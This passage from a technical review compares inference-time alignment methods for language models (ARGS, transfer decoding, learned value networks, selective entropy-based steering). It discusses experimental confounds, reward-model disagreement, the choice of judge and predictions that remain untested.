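Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found nearly the reverse in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*. In their tests on small pre-trained models, learned value networks worked well, while ARGS and transfer decoding made general answers worse. The table shows average scores from a separate reward model on 100 prompts of each kind.

| Model and requests | Reference model | ARGS | Transfer decoding | Value network, standard loss | Value network, new loss |
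|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, harmful | −6.47 | −3.51 | −4.52 | 12.99 | 16.25 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, general | 1.81 | −9.57 | −2.94 | 3.13 | 5.53 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, harmful | −21.17 | −17.34 | −18.38 | −6.37 | −3.78 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, general | −17.96 | −18.05 | −18.72 | −12.43 | −8.52 |

The comparison is uneven. The value networks were trained with an 8-billion-parameter reward model, whereas ARGS and transfer decoding used reward models the same size as the language model, such as 1.7 billion parameters for Qwen3-1.7B. Hu and colleagues also kept the default guidance strength from ARGS and GenARM in their main tests, while Wang, Lin and colleagues tuned it. Since reward models use different scales, a strength that suits one can be far too high for another.

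Hu and colleagues found that the standard loss, which fits every fragment's value to the final reward, produced nearly uniform values after the first few tokens. Such values give the decoder little guidance, as in the earlier three-letter example.

The new loss requires only that the average of the values over a response match the final reward. It performed better but has less theoretical support, because many different value functions minimise it. For example, a network could score every earlier fragment zero and put the whole total on the final token, which would minimise the loss but give no guidance until the end. The trained networks evidently found more useful solutions, but what they learned is neither the expected reward nor the soft value.

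### Steering only some tokens

Hu and colleagues then steered only where the reference model's next-token predictions were uncertain, as measured by entropy. Performance usually peaked when they steered between 20% and 80% of tokens. Steering about 20% often matched best-of-8 with roughly a quarter of the compute. Steering randomly chosen tokens did worse.

If the soft values were exact, skipping tokens could only move the decoder away from the tilted distribution. The benefit of skipping therefore suggests that the values contained errors or that the judge's preferences differed from the training reward.

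Small errors in the values could do real harm over a long response if they occur at steps where the reference model is confident. Suppose the reference model gives 1% probability to tokens that don't fit, and an error in the values multiplies their weight by $e$. Their probability rises to 2.7%, so a 500-token response contains about eight more of them. Skipping guidance at confident steps avoids this, and guidance usually has little benefit there anyway.

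### The choice of judge

A higher score from the guiding reward shows that the decoder can find responses that the reward scores highly, but not that those responses are better. Wang, Lin and colleagues demonstrated this with ARGS on Qwen3-8B. As they strengthened the guidance, the average reward rose, but ARGS's win-tie rate against the reference model, as judged by GPT-4, fell below 40%. Because ties count as successes, GPT-4 must have rated the reference model's response better on more than 60% of prompts.

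Capping the reward for each token at 2 prevented this decline. The paper's main method reshapes the reward around a threshold for each prompt. The paper proves that, among reshaped rewards between 0 and some limit $B$, the one that maximises the tilted distribution's expected original reward gives $B$ to responses above the threshold and 0 to those below it. A smoothed version raised controlled decoding's average reward on Qwen3-8B from 3.09 to 3.23 in one comparison and from 3.10 to 3.37 in another. The theorem assumes that the original reward is the true one, so it doesn't guarantee better responses if that reward is a flawed proxy.

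Scoring outputs with a second reward model is a better test than scoring them with the guiding one, but the two models may share biases. Hu and colleagues used a second model from the same Skywork series as the reward model they used to train their value networks. They also checked some results with GPT-4o and found similar trends.

Less closely related reward models can disagree a lot. When Wang, Lin and colleagues had UltraRM and Skywork-Qwen rank ten responses from Qwen3, the two disagreed on 40% of pairs and chose the same best response for only 20% of prompts. Whatever the true ranking is, at least one of them must have misranked 20% or more of the pairs, which is far too many for the win-rate bounds on best-of-$n$ to be informative.

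The table summarises how the studies scored and compared their methods.

| Study | Judge | Compute compared with best-of-$n$ | KL divergence or value error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mudgal and colleagues | Guiding reward for length, a larger model for chat | Matched in some tests | KL measured for tokens, bounded for blocks; value network checked on finished responses |
| Chakraborty and colleagues | Guiding reward and GPT-4 | Not matched | KL in one of six setups |
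| Rashid and colleagues | Separate reward model and GPT-4 | Estimated but not matched | Neither |
| Zhou and colleagues | Correct answers | Matched only when both methods drew eight answers | KL measured |
| Wang, Zhou and colleagues | Correct answers | Matched | Neither |
| Wang, Lin and colleagues | Mostly the guiding reward, with GPT-4 and some other reward models | No comparison | Neither |
| Hu and colleagues | Related reward model, with some GPT-4o checks | Matched | Spread of values examined, but not their error |

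### Predictions that remain untested

*The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes maximising reward from matching a target distribution. The theorems on exact guidance and value errors mostly concern matching the tilted distribution, while most of these experiments measured only reward or accuracy. A decoder can do well on those measures and still be far from its target distribution, as Q♯ was.

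The predicted growth of errors with response length also remains untested on real tasks. A test would need a known target and responses of several lengths. Golowich and colleagues' two-prompt setup could provide the target. Researchers could then add errors of a known size to the values and check whether the distance from the target grows with the square root of the length.

None of the studies checked the suboptimality bounds for transfer decoding or Q♯ numerically. This would require knowing how far the borrowed model in transfer decoding falls short of the optimum, and how well the best network available to Q♯ can represent the true reward distribution. The experiments guided only open models of up to 70 billion parameters and some of the smaller PaLM 2 models, so it is unclear how much a learned value function would add to the strongest models of 2026.
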